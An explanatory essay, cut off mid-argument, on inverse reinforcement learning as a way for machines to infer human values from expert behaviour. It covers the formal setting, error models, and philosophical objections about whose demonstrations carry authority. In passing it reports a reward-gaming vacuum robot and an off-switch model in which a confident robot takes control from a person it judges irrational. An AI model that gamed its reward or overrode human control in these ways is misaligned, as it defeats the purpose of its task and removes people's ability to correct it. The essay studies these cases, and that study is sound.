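# Expert behaviour as a guide to human values, and the choice of whose demonstrations to learn from

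## What inverse reinforcement learning takes from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a group of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores actions or outcomes, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL is called "inverse" because the program starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function. Anyone whose behaviour the program learns from is a demonstrator. A demonstrator is an "expert" if the method treats their behaviour as the best possible, or nearly so.

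Engineers wanted such methods because good reward functions are hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver has to balance following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and the kerb at once. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the reward function for driving well. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Other researchers have since hoped that AI systems might learn human values in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans, who think the idea promising and have catalogued its pitfalls, name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its most notable proponent. This larger project rests on the assumptions, which hardly matter for lane-keeping, that the person observed behaves as human values require and that somebody has chosen the right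 person to observe.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state $s$, for instance the positions of a car and its neighbours. The agent takes an action $a$, such as braking, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The reward function attaches a number $R(s,a)$ to each step, and the agent tries to make the expected total

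$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

as large as it can. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that reaches the highest possible expected total is optimal.

Nobody can list a separate reward for every traffic situation, so researchers often build the reward out of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action. In the simplest version the reward is linear, a weighted sum:

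$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots = w \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The engineer chooses the features $\phi$ in advance, so only the weights $w$, which express how the demonstrator trades one feature against another, are unknown. Abbeel and Ng's features, for example, recorded which lane the car was in and how far it was from the nearest car in that lane.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in its standard form, which is to infer the missing reward function of a decision process from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use this to model how humans and animals learn, and to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

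Copying an expert's actions without learning a reward function works for some tasks. But Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a car blindly repeating an expert's path will fail on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. A reward function can guide the car through traffic the expert never met.

### A driver who will wait ten seconds but not thirty

Suppose a driver comes to a crossing where people step out from behind parked cars. Slowing down would add 10 seconds to the trip and remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of injuring a pedestrian. The driver slows down. On another day, the only way to remove the same risk is a detour that adds 30 seconds, and the driver doesn't take it.

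Take two features, seconds lost and the probability of an injury, and give each second a weight of $-1$, so that seconds become the unit of everything else. Let $w$ be the number of seconds that the driver would give up to prevent one certain injury. Removing the risk is then worth $w/1000$ seconds. Since the driver paid 10, $w/1000$ is at least 10. Since the driver would not pay 30, it is at most 30. So

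$$10{,}000 \le w \le 30{,}000.$$

The driver treats an injury to a pedestrian as equivalent to a delay of between 2 hours 47 minutes and 8 hours 20 minutes, but may never have thought of any such figure.

The calculation gives only a range, and even that depends on generous assumptions. If both weights are zero, every option scores zero, so slowing down and driving on are equally good, and the driver's behaviour is optimal, as any other behaviour would be. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. Ng and Russell called the wider problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards all make the observed policy optimal. As a rule of thumb, they suggested picking, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This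 rules out the zero reward, under which no policy is worse than any other, but it is a convention for breaking ties and adds no evidence about the driver.

Some of the leftover ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that changing the scale of a reward never changes the optimal policy, so an observer can ignore the scale. Other differences do change the policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. For example, a $w$ of 10,000 and a $w$ of 30,000 both fit everything the driver has done so far, but they lead to different choices at a third crossing, where waiting 200 seconds would remove a 1-in-100 risk. If $w$ is 10,000, removing the risk is worth 100 seconds, so the car should drive on. If $w$ is 30,000, it is worth 300 seconds, so the car should wait.

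Abbeel and Ng found a way for a learner to perform about as well as an expert without having to recover the expert's true reward. Under a linear reward, the expected total that a policy earns is $w \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. If a learner's policy produces the same $\mu$ as the expert's, the two earn the same reward whatever $w$ is. Their algorithm therefore starts from an arbitrary policy, looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is negligible. They proved that it ends with performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function. If the expert's aims are bad, the learner will therefore serve them about as well as the expert does.

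### Allowing for mistakes

Real drivers are inconsistent. Suppose this one had accepted the 30-second detour on Monday and refused the 10-second delay on Tuesday. Then $w$ would have to be at least 30,000 and at most 10,000. Strict optimality leaves an observer with two kinds of explanation: a driver who cares about nothing, or one who enjoys both delay and injuries. (The perverse reading does satisfy the inequalities.)

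To avoid such conclusions researchers use an error model, an assumption about how behaviour departs from what would best serve the person's values. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes as the standard model of human decision-making. For a choice among actions it reads

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)},$$

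where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are more likely, and the larger the gap in value, the more reliably the person picks the better one.

The parameter $\beta$ expresses how rational the observer takes the person to be. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost always picks the best option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that in the limit each choice turns back into a hard inequality like the two above. They also offer a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution fits this knowledge while assuming the least beyond it.

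Suppose the driver's true weight is 20,000, so that slowing down at the first crossing is better by 10 seconds' worth of reward. The driver slows down 73% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and over 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. $\beta$ also determines how much an observer can infer from the driver's choices. The original pair of choices (accept 10 seconds, refuse 30) is nearly 150 times as probable under a weight of 20,000 as under 40,000 at $\beta = 0.5$, but only about twice as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. An observer who overestimates the driver's rationality will mistake slips for preferences, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports that overestimating rationality is particularly harmful.

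Even a better error model does not identify a single reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) covers three common models of the expert: strictly optimal, optimal with a bonus for randomness, and Boltzmann. Under each model, the expert's behaviour is compatible with a whole set of rewards.

### Competence, endorsement and authority

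Suppose a manufacturer wants to build the driver's exchange rate between time and injury into every car it sells, on the grounds that the expert's behaviour shows human values. This reasoning combines three claims, any one of which can be false while the other two are true. The first, competence, is that the behaviour serves the driver's own aims. The second, endorsement, is that those aims are values the driver would stand by after informed reflection. The third, authority, is that those values are the right standard for other people.

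Of the three, the formal theory states only competence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls it the "demonstration-by-expert" assumption, meaning that the observed behaviour maximises the sum of rewards. A driver might be willing, on reflection and rightly, to give up 100,000 seconds (more than a day) to spare a stranger an injury, but wrongly believe that the risk at the crossing is 1 in 5,000. Removing that risk would then seem worth 20 seconds, so the driver would accept the 10-second delay and refuse the 30-second one. An observer who knows the true risk, and assumes the driver does too, would again compute a weight between 10,000 and 30,000, which is too low by a factor of at least three. Steinhardt and Evans give the everyday example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An IRL system that assumes this person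 has full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk.

A demonstrator may also still be learning how to act well, as a new driver is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, regard the assumption of near-optimal behaviour as a big limitation in such cases. A skilled person may instead depart from the best behaviour on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert behaviour is not generally the best way to teach an IRL system, because a demonstrator can do better by giving up some reward to convey more information. For example, when a driving instructor brakes early and hard to make a point, the braking is a poor guide to how much the instructor minds braking.

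Behaviour can also serve an aim that the person would not endorse on reflection. Suppose a driver knows that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and, while driving and wanting to get home, treats a pedestrian's injury as equivalent to 20,000 seconds of delay, or about five and a half hours. The driving serves that aim perfectly well. But when shown the figure over dinner, the driver is appalled and names a far higher one. If the higher figure is also the right one for everybody, then only the middle link, endorsement, has broken.

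This driver could also be called incompetent, since the driving did not serve what the driver "really" wanted. Whether to say so is partly a question of wording, but the two failures need different repairs. An observer could correct the mistaken estimate of 1 in 5,000 with a better account of what the driver believed about the crossing. That would not help with the driver who is appalled at dinner, whose beliefs were accurate. The observer has to ask that driver, or find other evidence of what the driver would stand by.

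Authority fails alone only if the driver knows the risk, acts on it consistently, and calmly accepts the figure of 20,000 seconds when told it. This driver says that time is precious and that pedestrians should look where they are going. IRL has then succeeded, because the inferred reward is the driver's own and the driver endorses it. But the driver is trading their own delay against a pedestrian's injury, and it remains an open question why their rate of exchange should bind the pedestrian or the owner of another car.

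In Abbeel and Ng's own experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In the style they labelled "Nice", the top priority was to avoid collisions, and in "Nasty" it was to hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated both. The weight on collisions behind the learned policy was negative for Nice (−0.077) and positive for Nasty (0.234), and the Nasty learner spent about 13% of its time in collision, compared with 12% for its teacher. The demonstrations had no authority, and the researcher, who was play-acting, didn't endorse them either. This made no difference to the method, which used only the driving.

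Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which infers from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not come to want coffee itself. It should act to increase that person's reward. This refinement to the theory settles how a machine should use one person's reward on that person's behalf, but it does not help the pedestrian.

The number of claims needed depends on what the inferred reward is for. Ng and Russell's scientific use, explaining how an animal or a person behaves, requires only that the subject be competent or that we have a good model of its incompetence. A machine that helps the driver with private affairs also needs endorsement if it is to serve the driver's considered wishes rather than passing ones. Setting the rule for how cars treat strangers requires all three claims.

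### Two meanings of "expert"

The word "expert" makes it easy to miss how much that last step adds. In robotics, it refers to skill. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the expert is typically a human operator "or a pre-existing control policy", which may be software. They ask "Who is the expert?" and warn that the choice affects the quality of what the robot learns, but by quality they mean how well it performs the task. In ethics, a moral expert is someone whose judgement about what is right deserves deference, a status nobody attributes to a control policy.

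An argument can start by using "expert" to mean someone with skill and end by using it to mean someone with good values. For example, someone might argue that because good drivers are experts, and IRL recovers what experts are optimising, a car that learns from good drivers will have the right values about risk to pedestrians. The premises are only about skill, and they are equally true of a getaway driver, who may care little about pedestrians. This confusion does little harm in a narrow task, because someone has already decided what counts as doing the task well. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the formal problem with an expert human driver "demonstrating desired driving behaviour", where an engineer has already decided which behaviour is desired. But elsewhere the same post discusses inferring "human values", for which no engineer has made that decision.

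A defender of the argument could reply that driving skill has a moral component. An examiner fails a candidate, even one who steers well, for frightening pedestrians, so "expert driver" already means someone who takes proper care of others. The reply is fair for driving, and probably for nursing and other occupations with strict professional standards. But examiners and legislators supplied that moral content when they decided who counts as a good driver, before anyone recorded a demonstration.

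## The case for treating expert behaviour as evidence of values

Some people who want machines to learn values from human behaviour think ordinary competent behaviour is a good enough guide, at least compared with the alternatives. Others think it is good evidence only if the observer has a sensible account of the mistakes in it. Few in either group claim that anyone behaves perfectly.

### Why not write the values down?

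Both camps start from the problem with written objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, cite the example of a vacuum robot whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. The designers wanted a clean floor but rewarded the act of cleaning as a proxy. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell connects such cases with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. He expects any objective that a programmer writes down directly to be only correlated with what people want.

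We can often name what we want, but it is hard to express it in terms a program can compute. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps our "personal happiness", which is difficult to write as a function of lanes, speeds and distances. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point to a second difficulty, the number of cases. The designer of a supermarket robot would have to think in advance of lost children, wet floors and elderly shoppers who need help, and choose a sensible reward for each.

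Data on human behaviour is abundant. Wu and Lin note that data on people shopping or wandering around a commercial district is fairly easy to gather. In *Human-Compatible AI*, published by Noema, Russell imagines a separate model of preferences for each of the world's billions of people. He thinks future systems could manage this, since Facebook already keeps track of more than two billion individuals.

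Hadfield-Menell also argues for interpreting behaviour as the pursuit of goals because this helps an observer generalise. Suppose a woman takes the same bus every morning. When the drivers strike, an observer with only a list of her past actions has no idea what she will do, but one who supposes she is trying to get to work can guess that she will walk or call a taxi.

### What matching an expert guarantees

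A theorem supports the claim that behaviour is a good enough guide to values. In Abbeel and Ng's method, a learner tries to match the expert's feature totals. Real matches are never exact, so Abbeel and Ng worked out how much worse than the expert the learner can do when the match is close.

Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, and let the absolute values of the expert's true weights $w^*$ add up to at most 1. (Without some such limit the result would be empty, because multiplying every weight by a thousand multiplies every shortfall by a thousand.) Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature totals and $\mu$ for the learner's, and suppose that the distance between them is at most $\epsilon$. Then

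$$|w^*\cdot\mu_E - w^*\cdot\mu| = |w^*\cdot(\mu_E-\mu)| \le \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu_E-\mu\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the expert's reward and the learner's. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The last step holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Since the argument doesn't depend on the particular value of $w^*$, the bound holds for every permitted reward, including the expert's own. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets the "reward function" that the algorithm finds as just its latest test for telling the expert apart from the policies found so far.

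In the "Nice" demonstration from Abbeel and Ng's driving data, the driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, 20.3% in the middle lane and 13.3% in the left. The learned policy spent 60.4%, 22.9% and 9.0% of the time in those lanes, and almost never hit anything. The widest gap is 4.2 percentage points, in the left lane. A reward that puts all its weight on the left lane would therefore differ between the driver and the learned policy by 0.042 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. No permitted reward built only from the lane, off-road and collision features that Abbeel and Ng list could differ by more.

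Abbeel and Ng also give a worst-case bound on the number of demonstrations needed, which is about 19,000 for 15 features, a tolerance of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence. In practice the algorithm needed far fewer, as its success with two-minute driving demonstrations suggests. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 squares, it approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that simply repeated the expert's actions in squares covered by the demonstrations needed far more.

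The theorem guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding". The learner matches what the expert did rather than what the expert was attempting, so a learner trained on a clumsy driver will drive about as clumsily.

The choice of features also matters a great deal. If the true reward depends partly on something the features omit, the learner may fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the size of the missing part. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is a reasonable description when the missing part is minor, such as a slight dislike of potholes. But if the features cover lanes and cars and leave out pedestrians, a learner could match the expert on every feature and still run people over.

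### Most people, most of the time

A guarantee of matching the expert's performance is useful only if the expert behaves well. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances, which would make their behaviour worth learning from. They don't use IRL, partly because demonstrations of a single task are likely to come from a small number of people. Instead, they propose recording many people doing many different things, such as jogging, shopping or wandering about. People with different goals have little in common except their ethical code, so that code should stand out while personal quirks average out.

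In their method, ethics shaping, an engineer writes a reward for the task alone. The program then compares the agent's policy with a policy estimated from the human data. If the agent is more likely than people to do something they almost never do, it receives a penalty. If it is less likely than people to do something they nearly always do, it receives a bonus for doing it. Both adjustments grow with the divergence between the two policies. In all other cases, the engineer's reward is unchanged.

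Wu and Lin tested this on a robot that had to fetch milk from the far corner of a 10-by-10 room containing 16 babies, five of them crying. The written reward was 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, so all 48,620 shortest routes were equally good, including the ones over the babies. With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It comforted more than the "humans" in the data because it could plan its route to reach them.

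However, those humans were simulated. Wu and Lin generated the data with a random walk that, with probability 0.95, avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to it. In a driving test, their simulated people prioritised avoiding injured cats over avoiding collisions with other cars, a ranking that many passengers would dispute. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a norm when most of the behaviour in the data follows it. The method assumes that real people mostly follow good norms, which the experiments could not test.

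The assumption is easy to accept for stepping on babies, but less so for how fast people drive past a school. Ethics shaping can also penalise unusual goodness. If one passer-by in a hundred stops to help an injured stranger, and the engineer has set the threshold for "almost never" at 2%, ethics shaping will penalise an agent that usually stops.

### Serving preferences without copying conduct

Russell's defence doesn't require people to behave well. In his 2017 TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he imagines a listener who admits to behaving badly and taking things from the fridge, and who doesn't want a robot that acts the same way. Russell answers that the robot will not copy the behaviour and may even help the person resist the urge.

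The answer rests on the design that Russell sets out in his book *Human Compatible*, in which a machine should have no goals beyond satisfying human preferences. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) explains that, under this proposal, the machine should also be unsure what those preferences are, so that it needs to look to people for guidance. In the Noema piece, Russell says he would rather speak of preferences than values, because "values" brings in preconceptions about morality, and he regards "putting in values" as precisely the mistake to avoid. He thinks the machine should try to predict which life each person would prefer, and should treat its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

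A machine can learn what people want from their behaviour without copying it, just as a robot can learn that someone wants coffee without wanting coffee itself. In *Help understanding preferences and evil*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone worries that a machine that learns from our behaviour will learn to lie, steal and cheat. The reply is that people typically do these things to get something else they want. A machine that learns that a burglar needs rent money could help him get it honestly.

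In private affairs, this resolves much of the worry about authority, because each person has to be an authority only on their own life and nobody's conduct sets the standard for anyone else. The hard case is still the driver who calmly treats a pedestrian's injury as being as bad as 20,000 seconds of delay, because a car that served only this driver would act on that trade-off without copying any behaviour.

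If the car serves the pedestrian too, it has two models of preference, and the pedestrian's will treat the injury as much worse. The car then needs a rule for weighing one person's preferences against the other's, and it can't get that rule by predicting what each of them wants. Russell's reply therefore removes the need to choose a model citizen, but the question of authority remains, now as a question of how much weight each person's preferences should get. It also remains for anyone who harms others as an end in itself, since the LessWrong reply covers only what people *typically* do.

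The early formal theory did not cover this. In the podcast, Hadfield-Menell says he is still trying to understand what is possible with one robot and one person. With two people, such as a system's designer and its user, he sees a trade-off between the designer's control over the system and the system's responsiveness to the user, which he calls an interesting ethical question.

The person at the fridge poses a different problem, because to help them resist, the machine has to judge that the raid is a lapse and that they really prefer to keep their resolution. Hadfield-Menell describes a model in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. If the robot is uncertain about its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational, it always lets them. With even a little irrationality, this is no longer guaranteed. Once the robot is very confident about what the person wants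 and thinks they may be irrational, its best choice in the model is to take control away from them. So a machine meant to protect people from their own lapses needs a good account of what a lapse is.

### Reading preferences through mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to supply such an account in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They mention someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats choices as optimal apart from random slips may predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. More data won't help, because the smoker departs from their own wishes in the same direction every day.

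Evans and colleagues built two systematic departures into the observer's model. The first is false belief, where the agent plans with its own, possibly mistaken, probabilities about the world. The second is hyperbolic discounting, where a person multiplies the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k=1$ and time in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so a month ahead the same person prefers to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when day 30 comes.

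In the worked case, Alice sets out across a small town towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. To see how this can happen, suppose (the figures are only an illustration) that doughnuts are worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, while the café is worth nothing on arrival and 7 one step later. Again $k=1$. At the start the doughnut shop is five steps away and the café seven:

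$$\text{doughnuts: } \tfrac{10}{6}-\tfrac{8}{7}\approx 0.52, \qquad \text{café: } \tfrac{7}{9}\approx 0.78.$$

So Alice heads for the café. Four steps later she is right beside the doughnut shop, and the comparison has flipped:

$$\text{doughnuts: } \tfrac{10}{2}-\tfrac{8}{3}\approx 2.33, \qquad \text{café: } \tfrac{7}{5}=1.4.$$

Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she does not foresee the change. Beth has similar preferences but foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

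The observer must work backwards from Alice's walk to her preferences. The walk is inefficient whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because she set out for it. But she can't value it much more, because she didn't walk past the shop. This reading bounds her preference from both sides, as the driver's choices bounded the weight on injuries, even though a strict optimality assumption could not explain her walk at all.

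In one test, the agent chose doughnuts in two episodes and the café in one. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, but the model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. They showed the same episodes to 50 people, and 54% also judged that the agent preferred the café.

That is weaker support than it sounds. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either way, which already includes an even split. The usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of about 14 points. The human judges did not clearly favour the café, though they seem to have rejected the simple rule that whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most.

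Other experiments in the paper show that observers' explanations depend on their background knowledge. A group of 120 participants had seen the agent go to the café before and knew that the agent was well informed. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's lapse and Beth's detour. Another 71 participants without this background rated false beliefs or plain preferences higher than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, and Beth might have wanted noodles but found the noodle shop closed.

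Human judgement was the only standard available, since fictional walkers have no true preferences to check against, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. Their model also treats Alice's undiscounted values as her preference, which favours what she planned to have for lunch over what she ate. Most people would probably agree with that choice, and the smoker certainly would, but the modellers made it before they looked at any behaviour.

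### Learning the mistakes from data

An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misread a person's values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

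Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias along with the reward. They treat a person as a planner, a function that takes a situation and a reward and returns a policy. If the planner can be any function, every reward fits every behaviour, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of the method, the observer also knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, the observer assumes the person is close to optimal.

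They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some demonstrators were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically (naively or with foresight), some were short-sighted, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type came in a steady form, which always took what seemed to it the best action, and a noisy Boltzmann form. The score is the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Averaging the results of Shah and colleagues separately for steady and noisy demonstrators gives the following:

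| Method | Steady | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume a Boltzmann demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator, exact planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The first four methods use a neural network as an approximate planner. The last replaces it with an exact calculation.

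On average, learning the planner works better than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their method because using a neural network as the planner reduces the reward. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner reached 98% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%. They say this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The full results favour learning more than that suggests, because the exact planner did better almost only with steady demonstrators. With a purely Boltzmann demonstrator, the exact planner reached just 9% of the maximum reward.

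The left-hand column gives some support to the view that plain behaviour is good enough. Nearly all the steady demonstrators were biased, yet assuming they were optimal worked as well as learning their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because an observer can identify the best square if a biased walker eventually reaches it, and can ignore the odd route. The same might hold for other tasks where the end result is most of what matters, but it won't help with the graduate student, who never reached the goal.

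The assumption of near-optimality was also essential. When Shah and colleagues did not start the learned planner from an optimal one, the score fell to roughly zero. Their experiments used no real people. Applying the better of the two learning methods to real people would require cases in which the observer already knows what someone wanted.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a person acts badly at first but improves, rather than that the person is near-optimal throughout. In their models, the person either converges on a Boltzmann policy or is "no-regret", which roughly means that the person's average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings, and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. The assumption of improvement fits new drivers better than it fits the smoker, who may never improve.

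### Why a good performer can be a poor teacher

The discussion so far has assumed that the demonstrator does a task while a machine watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this makes poor use of what the person knows. Someone who makes coffee efficiently shows a robot very little. A better teacher would explain the steps, point out the spare supplies and show what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

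Their framework, cooperative IRL, is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one small example, they make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially regards every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

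Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. Under the demonstration-by-expert assumption, the human makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the pair is worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. By the same arithmetic, one of each is the better demonstration whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, although an expert would choose it only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

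An observer can learn more from even a real mistake than from expert behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to get the larger reward, so an observer can see which one they prefer.

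Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main experiment is a navigation task on a grid with more than one area of high reward. The expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there. A robot that watches this learns little beyond where the best spot is, so when it later starts from a random place, it has a poor estimate of the rewards elsewhere on the map. A demonstrator who is trying to teach visits both high-reward areas and collects less reward along the way, but the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map is much more accurate as a result.

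They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including the reward the robot lost through imperfect knowledge. The demonstrators were again simulated, and the algorithm that generated the instructive paths was given the robot's way of interpreting them, which a human teacher would have to guess. The robot ran ordinary IRL and made no allowance for being taught. It learned best from instructive paths when it assumed that the demonstrator made a moderate amount of error. A robot that assumed purely random behaviour learned nothing, and under the assumption of perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which was right.

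## The case that behaviour cannot show what is right

Even with an excellent teacher and a good account of the teacher's mistakes, a robot could at best learn what the teacher wants. Some philosophers object that this is the wrong kind of thing to learn, because no record of conduct can supply a moral standard, however good the conduct or the record. They think the standard has to come from somewhere else.

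### Choosing whom to watch

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses the hope that machines could learn from examples, so that their designers need not write down moral principles. A machine might learn good conduct from a moral expert, or values from a large dataset of ordinary behaviour. Designers might also let many simulated agents interact and keep the ones that seem most moral. Gabriel thinks these projects may be worthwhile, but each still requires somebody to make a moral judgement about who the moral expert is, whose behaviour belongs in the dataset, or what makes one agent more moral than another. Gabriel asks, for instance, whether to exclude people who are manifestly unethical or unreasonable.

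Suppose a company records a thousand drivers and discards the fifty who drive most dangerously. The remaining data shows fairly careful driving, partly because the company had already decided that dangerous driving is bad. If it had discarded the fifty slowest drivers instead, the same learning algorithm would have learned a different reward.

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) describe a real robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did. The paper suggests that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. The real wheelchair's developers had put a norm into the machine by choosing polite people for it to watch.

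Gabriel also doubts that people's choices have much authority, even over their own affairs. People choose things that harm them, for reasons such as ignorance or addiction. Some want to interfere in other people's private lives, or to see others fail. People also adapt to what they have. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has lived with misfortune and few opportunities may accept deprivation more easily. A machine that perfectly served this person's preferences would give them less than it gave someone who had grown up expecting more.

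A good error model could help with ignorance and addiction but not with malice, because a person who wants to hurt a rival and succeeds has made no mistake for the model to correct.

### From "is" to "ought"

Gabriel's argument draws on a distinction between facts and values that philosophers usually trace to David Hume. Hume remarked that moral writers move from claims about what *is* the case to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how the second kind follows from the first.

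Some valid arguments derive an "ought" from an "is", so the usual claim that nobody can do this is false as it stands. In an example from the logician A. N. Prior, the premise that tea-drinking is common in England entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But nobody who accepts the premise learns anything from this argument about how to treat New Zealanders. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, therefore makes a narrower claim: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." Roughly, a conclusion is relevantly normative if someone who already accepts the premises can learn something from it about what ought to happen.

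Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use Singer's formulation against attempts to learn ethics from behaviour alone. Applied to the crossing with the parked cars, the argument they attack looks like this:

1. Most drivers slow down at the crossing.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
3. Therefore a self-driving car ought to slow down at the crossing.

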